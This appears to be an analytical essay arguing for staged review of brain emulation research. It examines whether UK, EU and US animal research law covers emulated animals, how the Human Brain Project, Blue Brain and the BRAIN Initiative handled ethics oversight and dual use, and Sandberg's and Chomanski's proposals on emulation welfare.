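# Staged Review for Brain Emulation Research: Lessons from Embryo, Organoid and Dual-Use Oversight

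## Brain emulation and the case for reviewing it in stages

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the behaviour of a particular nervous system by running the same internal dynamics as the original, at some chosen level of detail. No one has built one that closely matches its animal, even for a worm with 300 neurons, but data on small animals are arriving quickly. Neuroscientists want emulations as research tools. With a digital mouse brain, a researcher could damage one circuit, run the brain, restore it and try again, as often as needed. But mice can suffer, so an emulation close enough to the original to be useful in this way might suffer too, and the people running it could do a great deal of harm before they found out.

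Staged review is one possible safeguard. A project must pause at a series of gates, and at each one a named reviewer decides whether it may continue and on what conditions. The gates grow stricter as emulations become more complete. No regulator, funder or journal appears to run such gates for brain emulation today, but research on human embryos, lab-grown neural tissue and dangerous pathogens has them in some form.

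### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), is the main technical survey of the field. It takes its central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by whatever internal means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causes. The report uses the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that produced it. Asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, the model will probably invent an answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

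An emulation and a model that only reproduces an animal's behaviour can look identical from the outside. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026), Bingni Brunton and two others connected the wiring of a worm to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result walked like a real fly but was biologically meaningless. Because realistic behaviour is very little evidence that a model is an emulation, anyone who wants to know has to look at how its makers built it.

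For that purpose the survey has a checklist. On the website of the finished version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define a minimal brain emulation by five conditions:

- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- It takes its wiring from an accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and of the synapses through which they signal to one another.
- It includes different types of cell.
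- It models each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a single unit that sums its inputs and fires.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons exchange.

A model that meets all five conditions is only a candidate and can still be a poor copy, because its accuracy is measured separately.

"Whole brain" has its own test: at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The preprint of October 2025 had set the bar at 90% of neurons, and MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a project page from the company that coordinated the work, dates the final version to January 2026. Five percentage points can matter. The startup Eon Systems claims a complete fly emulation of over 125,000 neurons, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, which is roughly nine-tenths of the 140,000 that the survey gives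 for the animal. (Philip Shiu, one of the survey's five authors, holds equity in Eon, as the survey discloses.)

Building an emulation takes three capabilities. The first is recording activity in a living brain, either with fluorescent indicators that light up as neurons become active or with electrodes that detect spikes directly. Researchers use these recordings to measure what wiring alone cannot show, such as how strongly and how fast each neuron responds, and later to test the model against.

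Mapping structure comes next, and it destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section while people correct its mistakes.

The last capability is running the model. Researchers choose how much detail to give each neuron, from a simple point neuron to equations for individual ion channels, and fit the parameters to the recordings. Ideally, they also connect the model to a real or simulated body so that its outputs affect its later inputs.

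These capabilities are advancing at different rates. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map ever larger brains, while recordings of single cells in those brains stay patchy for the foreseeable future. Modellers of a large brain would then have to infer how its neurons behave from how they look. They might reproduce the wiring correctly but get the neurons' behaviour wrong, and nobody can say what the resulting brain would experience.

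### From worm to human

The survey follows five animals, and Zanichelli and colleagues give these approximate sizes:

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*), adult | 300 | 0.002 |
| Zebrafish, larva | 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly, adult | 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse, adult | 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human, adult | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

By late 2026, brain emulation research has come far only in small animals. For the worm, researchers have about ten connectomes, recordings that cover roughly half the neurons, and models with simulated bodies that reproduce basic behaviours. Recordings of the zebrafish larva cover about 80% of its brain, and a connectome of the whole brain is still under construction, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language account of the field. Researchers have finished maps of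 a female fruit fly's brain and a male's central nervous system. Januszewski and Jain (2026), of Google, presented the male map on 3 September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Models of the fly's whole brain predict how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. In the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. In a human cortex sample of similar size, researchers have identified some 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104. Researchers have also run models approaching the size of a human brain on supercomputers, but these used heavily simplified neurons and served to test the computing systems.

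Forecasts from inside the field are optimistic. The survey's three-page summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), forecasts emulations of animals with under a million neurons "within the decade", at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the project, says a human emulation is likely in the next few decades. These forecasters would like the field to attract money, so their predictions should be discounted somewhat. But even discounted, they matter for how rules are designed. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole map would take up to 17 years. In the same essay, Schons estimates that $100 million and about five years would be enough. If he is even half right, rules tied to calendar dates would be out of date almost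 at once, and rules tied to what a project has actually built would hold up better.

Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave ethics and consciousness out of their survey. In the summary, they give the matter one sentence, saying that constraints around animal and human welfare grow as brains get larger.

### Sentience, moral status and Sandberg's principle

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Something has moral status if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, unlike smashing a parked car, which wrongs the car's owner. *The Interests of Digital Minds* adds that many people feel they owe a loyal family dog much more than not harming it.

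In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe the main views of what gives a being moral status. A broadly Kantian view bases it on rational capacities, a broadly utilitarian view bases it on pain and pleasure, and mixed views are also plausible. They argue that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. If so, being made of silicon would not by itself disqualify anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in a review essay that it is far from settled whether consciousness is necessary or sufficient for moral status. For emulated animals, the practical worry is suffering, because nearly every view that gives animals any moral standing gives weight to their pain.

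Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, written while the subject was still hypothetical, held that emulated animals have uncertain moral status and proposed a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat them. He told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that no easy proof exists. But an emulation is meant to copy the causal structure of a brain, and if that structure produces pain in the animal, the copy may well be able to produce it too. The safe course is therefore to assume that the emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system", as BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes the paper, and to treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Researchers could give the emulation virtual painkillers or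 build it without pain systems.

The principle ties an emulation's protection to the animal it came from. It is doubtful whether a worm feels anything, and the same doubt would apply to an emulated worm, so it would get little protection. An emulated mouse would get roughly the protection a laboratory mouse gets, and an emulated human would have the claims of a patient. Sandberg had thus outlined, perhaps without intending to, a series of increasingly strict protections.

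However, the rule "treat it like the original" could require too little care if the emulation is defective. Sandberg told Live Science that early scans may be flawed and could produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. A badly tuned mouse emulation, for example, might be stuck in a state that no healthy mouse is ever in.

### If the software feels nothing

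The most serious objection is that reproducing a brain's functions may not reproduce its conscious experience. Sandberg's case relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do and not on what they are made of, and he lists it among the assumptions that emulation would test. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports a counterargument from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. Neurons constantly convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If consciousness arises from that conversion, and the specific hardware of neurons is essential to it, then a model that tracks only which neurons fire and when would omit the process that produces consciousness. To have any chance of producing experience, its makers would have to replicate the brain in much finer detail, perhaps below the level of the neuron.

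If Mandelbaum is right, virtual painkillers for a point-neuron mouse are a waste of effort, and rules that delay such work delay useful science for nobody's benefit. But he gives reasons to doubt that emulations feel anything, not proof that they don't. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that emulated mice feel pain at only one in ten. A laboratory that runs a painful procedure on a thousand emulated mice then does, in expectation, as much harm as one that performs it on a hundred living mice. Emulations are easy to copy, so the thousand could easily be a million. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected harm is close to zero even for a million copies, and the burden of precautions outweighs it. The objection therefore affects how heavy a burden the risk can justify, and a reviewer who takes it seriously would require less of researchers using coarse models and more of those using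 fine-grained ones. The objection is also weaker against other attempts to create experience in the laboratory, as Chomanski observes of brain organoids, small tissues grown from stem cells.

### Between a ban and no rule

Some philosophers would stop the work altogether. Chomanski reads Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl as warning that researchers could accidentally create suffering on an enormous scale, through engineering errors and because they cannot tell when a system has become conscious. They could not end the suffering if they did not know about it. Metzinger wants a global moratorium on research that aims at or knowingly risks artificial consciousness. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises his argument at length. Basl would settle for milder measures to reduce the risk.

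A ban meant to prevent suffering would have two drawbacks. It would keep living animals in experiments where emulated ones might one day replace them. Sandberg called the emulated animal the ideal lab animal in the talk behind IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), but insisted that it would need its own ethics. A ban would also cut off evidence about whether software can suffer. Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone will not settle the matter and that "we have to build these systems", ideally up to a human emulation that people could ask about its pain. This argument is uncomfortable because the experiment that answers the question may itself cause the harm. It is stronger for a worm or a fly, where modellers can learn which biological details matter with much less at stake.

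Without rules, everything depends on the conscience of whoever runs the model. Chomanski tests this arrangement with a story about a genie who offers a man named Balthasar the chance to create a child whose brain he would totally control. Accepting is permissible in a world where everyone reliably does what justice requires, and no one needs to watch him. It would be wrong in a world of sadists, where oversight wouldn't help because the overseers would be sadists too. Real laboratories fall somewhere between these extremes. Anyone with access to the computer can erase, alter or secretly copy an emulation, so Chomanski concludes that the question is mostly about institutions and what constrains the people in charge.

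Staged review suits this situation better than either extreme. Researchers are already working up from small brains to large ones, so light review of the smallest emulations would add little burden and would build experience before anyone attempts a mouse. Reviewers could also tighten or relax their requirements as evidence comes in. If neuroscientists found good reason to think Mandelbaum right, for example, reviewers could relax the requirements for coarse models. Large projects should also be easy to find. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and their summary puts the cost of a mouse emulation at a billion dollars or more.

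Once an insect's connectome is public, a small project can run a model of it on a single graphics processor. Pinheiro (2026) recounts in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that within weeks of the male fly map's release, programmers had put versions of the fly's wiring into Minecraft, Doom and trading bots. He stresses that none of this is mind uploading, and it probably harmed no one, but a review that covers only well-funded laboratories would have missed every one of these programmers. A deeper problem is that staged review assumes risk rises with something a reviewer can observe. If flies suffer, serious harm could begin at the stage where review is lightest.

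### The five parts of a gate

Any review gate, in any field, requires decisions on five things. These five come from analysis, not from any statute or published proposal for emulation.

1. The trigger is the observable fact about a project that brings the gate into play, such as the number of neurons in a model. An outsider has to be able to check it, which rules out sentience itself.
2. The evidence submitted is what the team must hand over: where the wiring data came from, for instance, whether the model includes pain pathways, and how many copies will run for how long.
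3. The reviewer is the named person or body with the power to decide. It might be a university committee, a funder or a public regulator.
4. The decision is the set of answers open to the reviewer, usually approval, approval with conditions, or refusal, along with how long an approval lasts.
5. The sanction is what happens to a team that skips the gate or breaks its conditions, from a lost grant or a rejected paper up to prosecution.

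Suppose a funder requires review before any grantee runs a model with more than a million neurons, a threshold that falls between insects and mice. A team planning a mouse emulation submits its wiring data and list of experiments to a panel, which approves the work for a year on condition that the team switches off the pain pathways. If the team leaves them on, it loses its grant. The rule covers only grantees, so a programmer without a grant could run the same model without review. Extending the rule to everyone would not help much, because the funder would have no grant to take away from the programmer.

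## Whether animal research law covers emulated animals

A university in the European Union needs a public authority's approval before it puts electrodes into a mouse's brain, but it could run a painful experiment on an emulated mouse without asking anyone. Animal research law already has most of the parts of a mandatory approval system, including reviewers who can refuse a project and penalties for going ahead anyway. However, the British, European and American rules apply only to animals, which they define in ways that exclude software. No court appears to have ruled on whether these laws cover emulations, though the wording is clear enough that an attempt to include them would probably fail.

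### The words that decide it

In Britain, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and "any living cephalopod", such as an octopus or squid. It covers laboratory mice, and zebrafish once they are old enough, but not fruit flies. To qualify, an emulated mouse would have to be both living and a vertebrate. The Act defines vertebrates as animals of the sub-phylum Vertebrata, and it treats an animal as living until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is destroyed. A program has no circulation, and its makers destroyed the original brain when they scanned it. Someone might still argue that software with the causal structure of a working brain is alive in the sense that matters, since the Act exists to limit suffering.

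The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) covers "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods", with the same result for all three species. An experiment counts as a "procedure" only if it may hurt the animal at least as much as a competently inserted needle would. An emulated mouse that felt anything could easily meet that threshold, but the directive would still not cover it because it would not be a live animal.

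The US Animal Welfare Act does not require an animal to be alive. Its definition of an animal, in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, begins with "any live or dead" and lists dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, plus any "other warm-blooded animal" that the Secretary of Agriculture decides is in use for research. That rules out fish and flies. The definition also excludes birds, rats and mice "bred for use in research", so the Act does not protect even a living laboratory mouse of the ordinary kind. Sandberg's principle of treating an emulation like its original would therefore give an emulated mouse no protection under the Act.

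In a 2002 law, Congress wrote the exclusion of rats, mice and birds into the Animal Welfare Act and ordered a report on the effects of including them. Congress asked how many laboratories and animals the change would affect, what it would cost and how to keep the burden down, but not whether rodents suffer. Emulations are far easier to multiply than mice, so objections about numbers and cost would probably come up again.

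Most American laboratory mice are protected by a condition on funding. The National Institutes of Health's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) covers "any live, vertebrate animal" in work that the US Public Health Service conducts or supports. The service includes the National Institutes of Health, a major funder of biomedical research. A company that experiments only on purpose-bred mice and takes no money from the service can stay outside both the Animal Welfare Act and this policy.

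| Rules | Laboratory mouse | Zebrafish larva | Fruit fly | Emulation of any of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK 1986 Act | Covered | Covered once it can feed itself | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU directive | Covered | Covered once it feeds itself | Not covered | Not covered |
| US Animal Welfare Act | Not covered if bred for research | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| US Public Health Service policy | Covered if the service conducts or supports the work | Covered on the same condition | Not covered | Not covered |

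### Triggers the law already has

All four regimes exclude some kinds of living animal. The British and European rules also exclude animals at early stages of development, and these age limits work much like the trigger of a gate. Britain protects unborn mammals once two-thirds of the gestation period has passed, about day 13 or 14 of 20 for a mouse. The European Union covers mammals from the last third of development, because of evidence that foetuses are at greater risk of pain and distress from then on. Fish larvae are covered once they can feed independently. According to Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, neither EU nor Norwegian law defines that moment more exactly, and laboratories commonly use the fifth day after fertilisation for zebrafish, a date that anyone can check. However, being able to feed doesn't show that a larva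 can feel, and nobody has shown that larvae begin to suffer on day five.

Legislators have also moved these thresholds in both directions. As first passed, the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* covered only vertebrates, and it protected mammals from halfway through gestation. Understanding Animal Research's *Octopus* reports that the common octopus was added in 1993, after a review of evidence about its well-developed nervous system and potential capacity for pain. *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* extended protection to all living cephalopods except embryos. The same regulations moved the mammal threshold from half to two-thirds of gestation, which removed protection from some foetuses.

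The octopus is an encouraging precedent for emulation, because evidence about its nervous system was enough to extend legal protection to a species very unlike a mouse, without proof that it suffers. But the law took another twenty years to protect that species' relatives, and emulations of small animals may arrive in much less time.

The European directive covers an animal below the age threshold if the laboratory will let it live past that age and the earlier procedure is likely to make it suffer then. A scientist who alters a mouse embryo in the first week of pregnancy therefore needs approval if the pup is likely to be in pain. A similar rule for emulations would apply while a team is still building the model. For example, a team that planned to leave out the neurons that dampen pain signals would need approval before the first run.

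### Could a minister add software?

Under the 1986 Act, a British minister can extend protection by order to any kind of invertebrate, such as fruit flies. An order that classed an emulated mouse as an invertebrate would be easy to challenge in court. The Act defines an invertebrate as any animal outside the Vertebrata, so even if an emulated mouse isn't a vertebrate, it would still have to be an animal, and the Act gives ministers no power to decide what counts as one.

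The European Commission and the US Secretary of Agriculture have even less power to extend the rules to emulated animals. The Commission can update most of the directive's annexes, which deal with matters such as cage standards and methods of killing, but only the European Parliament and Council can change which animals the directive covers. The Secretary can add only warm-blooded animals. NIH could make the change most easily, because it defines "animal" in a policy document that it can revise. However, the 1985 statute behind the policy requires NIH to write guidelines for the care of "animals", so a rule for software would be safer with its own legal basis.

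### Before and after the scan

The law does apply to the mouse that supplies the brain. Recording from a living brain with implanted electrodes is a procedure under the European Union directive, even under full anaesthesia, because pain relief doesn't exempt an experiment. But if a laboratory kills a mouse solely to use its brain tissue, the killing is not a procedure, although a competent person must still do it with as little pain as possible.

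Protection ends when the animal dies, just as the work of mapping its brain begins. No animal law applies to the tissue, the images made from it or the resulting data. A second laboratory could download the finished connectome and run the emulation without ever dealing with an animal committee.

European authorities can attach specific conditions to a project, so a regulator might try to attach conditions about the future emulation to the approval for the living mouse. But project conditions follow from an evaluation of harm to the animals, and an authorisation lasts at most five years, while the data can last indefinitely. The evaluation could also be one-sided, because it weighs suffering in the animals against expected benefits, which may include benefits to other animals. The prospect of sparing future mice would count in the project's favour, with no weight given to the possibility that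 the emulation might suffer.

### What an animal care committee would lack

In the United States, an institutional animal care and use committee reviews animal research. NIH requires at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist experienced in animal research, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, such as a lawyer or a member of the clergy, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Researchers tell the committee which species they want to use, how many animals and why, what they will do to them, how they will limit pain and how they will kill them. The committee can approve the work, demand changes or refuse, and no official of the institution can overrule a refusal. It inspects the animal facilities every six months, reviews each project in full at least every three years and can suspend work that breaks the rules. If an institution doesn't correct its failings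 after a warning, the director of NIH must suspend or revoke the grant.

This would be a good starting point for reviewing emulations, but the committee would be short of evidence. A veterinarian can examine a mouse that stops eating or hunches in a corner. An emulation without a simulated body can't do either, and one with a body may move normally because of how its makers connected it, as the digital sphinx did. The committee would need somebody who could analyze the model and determine whether it contained working pain pathways. The policy lets the committee invite outside consultants, though they can't vote.

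Emulated animals would also be hard to count under the law. An application has to give the approximate number of animals, but a modeller can save an emulation, hurt it, restore the saved state and repeat the experiment a thousand times. Inspectors would see only computers, or not even those if the laboratory rented its computing elsewhere, and many runs could take place between two inspections. Reviewers would therefore need logs of how many copies ran, for how long and under what stimulation, and animal facilities keep no comparable records.

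Metzinger complained in 2003 that the first conscious machines would have "no representatives in any ethics committee". Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* covers a talk in which Sandberg used the passage. Strictly speaking, animals have no representatives on these committees either, but they do have a veterinarian whose profession is to look after them, and no such profession exists yet for emulations.

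Under the US government principles that NIH reprints with its policy, researchers should assume that whatever causes pain in humans may cause pain in other animals, unless the contrary is established. This rule would transfer to emulated animals almost unchanged. It puts the burden of proof on the person who denies the pain, as Sandberg's principle does for emulations. Unlike Sandberg's principle, it has been US government policy since 1985.

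### The computer model as the humane choice

Animal research law rests on three aims known as the three Rs. Replacement means using methods without live animals wherever possible, reduction means using fewer animals, and refinement means causing each animal less suffering. Computer models count as a form of replacement. Under the 1985 US principles, researchers should consider "mathematical models, computer simulation, and in vitro biological systems".

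Governments have since put more money and effort into this aim. Britain launched its Replacing Animals in Science Strategy in November 2025 with £75 million. A year later, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Mini lab-grown human organs to boost search for new treatments* reported that public funders had given £2 million to ten organisations for work that included software to predict how a drug moves through the body, and that a new centre for validating alternatives had £30 million of government backing. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration and NIH each announced plans in April 2025 to rely less on animals, and both included computational models among the alternatives.

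Almost none of this software raises any question of suffering. A program that predicts how quickly the liver clears a drug, for example, doesn't simulate neurons. But the term "computer model" would also cover a mouse emulation. The validation centre's task is to build evidence and confidence in the alternatives, which mostly means finding out whether they give reliable answers. The aims the department describes don't include assessing whether a model might suffer.

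This gives researchers a reason to move their most painful experiments into software. A severe procedure on a living mouse needs a detailed application and may be refused, while the same procedure on an emulated mouse needs no application or approval. The European Union directive forbids a procedure on a live animal if EU legislation recognises another method of getting the result without one, so laboratories would have to use a mouse emulation if regulators ever recognised it as such a method. Regulators would be most likely to recognise an emulation that responded to injury and drugs very much as a mouse does, and on a functionalist view that emulation would also be the most likely to feel pain.

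The incentive is weak for now, because living mice are cheap and no mouse emulation exists. It would grow quickly after the first one, since copies would cost little. If emulations turn out to feel nothing, moving painful experiments into software would greatly benefit laboratory animals, and more real mice would die if a review slowed the move. The benefit would still come late because, as Sandberg pointed out in the talk Gizmodo covered, accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on real ones first.

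### Chomanski's alternative to committees

Chomanski doubts that extending existing law would help much. His 2022 paper is about vulnerability, which he defines by adapting the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's account. One being is extremely vulnerable to another if only the other can provide something it needs to flourish, and the other is free to withhold it. An emulated dog fits this description almost perfectly because it depends on whoever runs the computer for its surroundings, bodily states and continued existence.

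Chomanski extends the argument to animals by imagining another genie, who can save a city's dying stray kittens and puppies only by placing them with families. As in Balthasar's case, whether to accept the offer depends on what stops people from abusing their power over the animals. Chomanski therefore wants institutions that vet and monitor the makers of emulated animals and punish abuse.

But he thinks the obvious institutions would do this badly. Interest groups could capture a licensing body. The Animal Welfare Act excludes the most heavily used laboratory species, and he cites legal scholars who find it poorly enforced or even harmful to animals. He is also sceptical of institutional review boards, because little evidence shows that they protect research subjects. That last point is weaker than it looks, because a lack of evidence does not show that the boards fail, and the studies he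 cites concern boards that review research on people. American animal research goes before different committees with different duties, including regular inspections.

He proposes a market in which humanlike emulations would earn money and hire competing protection agencies. He accepts that this won't work for an emulated cat, which can't sign a contract or complain about poor protection. Instead he would let outsiders sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages, which would give people a financial reason to look for abuse and laboratories a reason to avoid it. He admits that plaintiffs would profit when abuse occurred, and suggests that liability insurers for the makers of emulations could help limit the problem.

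Rewarding outsiders for finding abuse is a useful idea, because committees see mainly what researchers show them. But legislators would still have to decide which models are covered and what counts as abuse, as they would under regulation, because a court can award damages only if the law already recognises the mistreatment of an emulation as a wrong. Chomanski himself worries that jurisdictions might compete for research by defining abuse narrowly. Lawsuits also come after the harm, when a program may already have run the painful experiment a million times. Insurers might do more good. If an insurer refused to cover a mouse emulation without an independent inspection, it would in effect make inspection a condition of the research, though only for laboratories with enough money to be worth suing.

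### The three Rs for software

Any reviewer could start with the three Rs. Replacement would mean using the model least likely to feel anything among those adequate for the scientific question. A team that only needs to predict how a mouse moves can use a simulation that reproduces the movements without emulating the brain. If the aim is to understand a single circuit, the team can run that circuit alone. The European Union directive already requires laboratories to prefer animals with the lowest capacity to suffer, which for emulations would favour a worm over a mouse.

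Reduction needs a unit other than the number of animals. Suppose a painful test takes ten minutes and a team runs it a thousand times from the same saved state. This could count as one mouse hurt a thousand times or a thousand mice hurt once each. Either way, if the emulation feels pain, it feels about 167 hours of it, even if a computer running the model at ten times normal speed finishes in under 17 hours. Reviewers should therefore limit the total simulated time under painful conditions rather than the number of mice. One advantage of emulations is that every run can start from an identical brain, so researchers don't need extra subjects to average out differences between individuals. They may still do more runs, because each extra run costs almost no money.

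Refinement has the clearest counterparts, but some, such as virtual painkillers, are harder to provide than they sound. Morphine acts on particular receptors, which a model built from point neurons may not include. Its makers would then have to imitate the drug by working out which cells to target and turning down their activity. The European ban on severe pain that is likely to last and can't be relieved could carry over as a rule to stop any run that involves such pain.

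Animal law also forbids hiding pain. In the European Union, researchers may not give an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless they also give it adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. The US principles forbid surgery on animals that are paralysed but not anaesthetised. An emulated mouse disconnected from its simulated body is in much the same position as the paralysed animal. It can't flinch or squeal, so an observer would see no sign of any pain it felt.

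## Ethics oversight in the Human Brain Project, Blue Brain and the BRAIN Initiative

Because animal law doesn't cover brain models, the programmes that build or fund them have had to decide for themselves whether to check for suffering. Three large programmes had reason to check. Blue Brain (2005–2024), at the Swiss university EPFL, tried to copy mouse brain tissue so closely that the copy would behave like the original, which amounts to emulation. The European Union's Human Brain Project (2013–2023) set out to simulate a human brain, but a 2016 restructuring shifted its focus to building shared tools for neuroscience. The US BRAIN Initiative, which NIH runs, mainly funds technology for studying living brains. There is no published evidence that any of the three reviewed a simulation for possible sentience, although the Human Brain Project spent more than €10 million on ethics.

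### The ethics bodies and their powers

About 5% of the Human Brain Project's researchers belonged to its Ethics and Society Division at launch, according to Uppsala University's *Ethical challenges of human brain simulation* (2013). Insiders give different figures for the division's share of the roughly €400 million in EU funding. *Beyond Research Ethics* (Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues, 2019) puts it at about 3%, and *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) at 4–5%.

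The division forecast where the research might lead, did philosophical work, consulted the public and managed ethical issues as they came up. Rainey, Stahl and colleagues describe how this management worked in *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*. Staff sent every task in the project questionnaires on topics ranging from the treatment of laboratory animals to the possibility of machine consciousness. They kept a registry of the approvals that laboratories needed. They also mapped each issue by how likely it was to arise and how much it would affect society, and made a plan for each one. Anyone, including the public, could submit a new issue through a website called the Point of Registration of Ethical Issues (PORE).

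Each part of the project also appointed ethics rapporteurs from its own researchers, engineers or managers. Once a year they wrote a one-page summary of the ethical issues in their colleagues' work and discussed it with the ethics staff and the Ethics Advisory Board, a panel of independent outside experts. The panel could take up an issue on its own initiative, but it could only advise the project's Science and Infrastructure Board. In the final phase the leader of the ethics work had a seat on that board, according to slides hosted by ERCIM.

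None of these people appears to have had the power to halt research already under way. Rainey and colleagues, who worked in ethics management, saw their job mainly as helping researchers take responsibility. When asked who was responsible for ethics in the project, they answered "You are!" Stahl and colleagues admit that their approach left open who had authority, how to enforce decisions in a conflict and what sanctions might be necessary.

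The project had one true gate. A group applying to join as a partner had to fill in an online ethics form, and the Science and Infrastructure Board could not consider the application until the ethics staff had cleared it (Guerrero, 2023, *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP*). This procedure had all five parts of a gate: a trigger (the application), evidence (the form), a reviewer (the ethics staff), a decision (clearance) and a sanction (exclusion). It applied only to newcomers. The European Commission's outside ethics reviewers checked the rest of the project, sometimes two or three times a year.

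In the United States, the BRAIN Initiative's Neuroethics Working Group is a panel of experts that gives NIH "input relating to neuroethics" (NIH BRAIN Initiative, *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting*, 2026). In 2018 it published guiding principles on matters such as safety, the privacy of brain data and harmful uses of neurotechnology. A separate subgroup's longer neuroethics report came out in 2019. Nova Policy Network's *Evaluating the Ethical Gov Gaps in the NIH Brain Initiative* describes the Initiative's ethics controls as still "advisory and not enforceable". That criticism fairly applies to the working group, but NIH could make the group's advice binding by making it a condition of grants, as it does with the rules on animal care.

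Blue Brain seems to have had no ethics body of its own. The Blue Brain Project's *FAQ* mentions independent scientists who verified its scientific milestones but nobody with a similar role in ethics. It may have had internal arrangements that it did not publish. The Human Brain Project's ethics procedures presumably covered Blue Brain's work for that project, but the project's grant supplied only about 5% of Blue Brain's budget.

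| Body | Advise | Require changes | Stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project ethics staff | Yes | Could request missing approvals and assign follow-up actions | Could block applications from new partners |
| Human Brain Project rapporteurs | Yes | No | No |
| Human Brain Project Ethics Advisory Board | Yes | No | No |
| European Commission ethics reviewers | Yes | Could ask for extra reports on how the project handled an issue | Presumably, through the grant |
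| BRAIN Initiative Neuroethics Working Group | Yes | No | No |
| Blue Brain | No ethics body found | – | – |

### What happened to dual use

Dual-use research is research with legitimate aims whose results someone could also use to do serious harm. It is the best-documented issue to pass through the Human Brain Project's procedure. The ethics team identified it while writing the proposal, along with about eight other topics, including consciousness. They couldn't work on everything at once, so they chose the topics most immediately relevant to the research. Data protection came first and dual use second.

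EU rules already required the project to focus exclusively on civil applications. The ethics team thought this too narrow, because police forces, intelligence agencies and political campaigns, as well as armies, can misuse brain research. The team began work on a formal opinion in 2015, then held an expert seminar in March 2016 and a workshop with the rapporteurs and the advisory board that November. The Danish Board of Technology, a partner in the project, also consulted 2,289 people in 12 countries, as it reports in *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*.

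In 2017 and 2018 the team ran workshops of about 20 people each in laboratories whose work seemed most open to misuse. The scientists suggested discussing science-fiction scenarios, which were close enough to their research to provoke a reaction but distant enough that they could criticise them freely. The discussions were confidential. Ulnicane and colleagues, who took part in this work, report that the participating teams changed how they described the possible implications of their research.

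The ethics team published the opinion in December 2018. Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues extended the term "dual use research of concern" to political, security and intelligence uses that could threaten people's safety or well-being. They also included work done "without responsible regard to such potential uses", so a team could fall under the definition through carelessness alone. The project's Directorate set up a Dual-Use Working Group the same month. About 15 people, most of them rapporteurs, met online for an hour every two months. The group's founders kept the workload light to avoid overloading the rapporteurs, and Ulnicane and colleagues concede that this may have limited how deeply it could examine any issue.

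By 2023 the practical results were modest. The project's Neurorobotics Platform, free software that connects brain models to simulated robots, had an open-source licence that did not let its developers forbid military use, so they put a disclaimer on the website. They also suggested a risk-benefit analysis and a change of policy to address the conflict between open science and preventing misuse. The project had more control over its neuromorphic computers, machines whose circuits imitate neurons, because it ran them itself. Users had to sign an agreement that ruled out dual uses of concern. But Guerrero points out that the makers of one of these systems, SpiNNaker, would have no obligation to restrict the boards they sold in future.

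Over roughly a decade, the response to the issue had grown from a map to a disclaimer, a user agreement and a good deal of training. A reviewer with power over software releases could have required a more restrictive licence before publication, but that would have made the project less open. Brain emulation projects would face the same choice. Once a team releases a working mouse emulation under an open licence, no ethics board can add conditions on how people treat the copies.

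### What the programmes said about sentience

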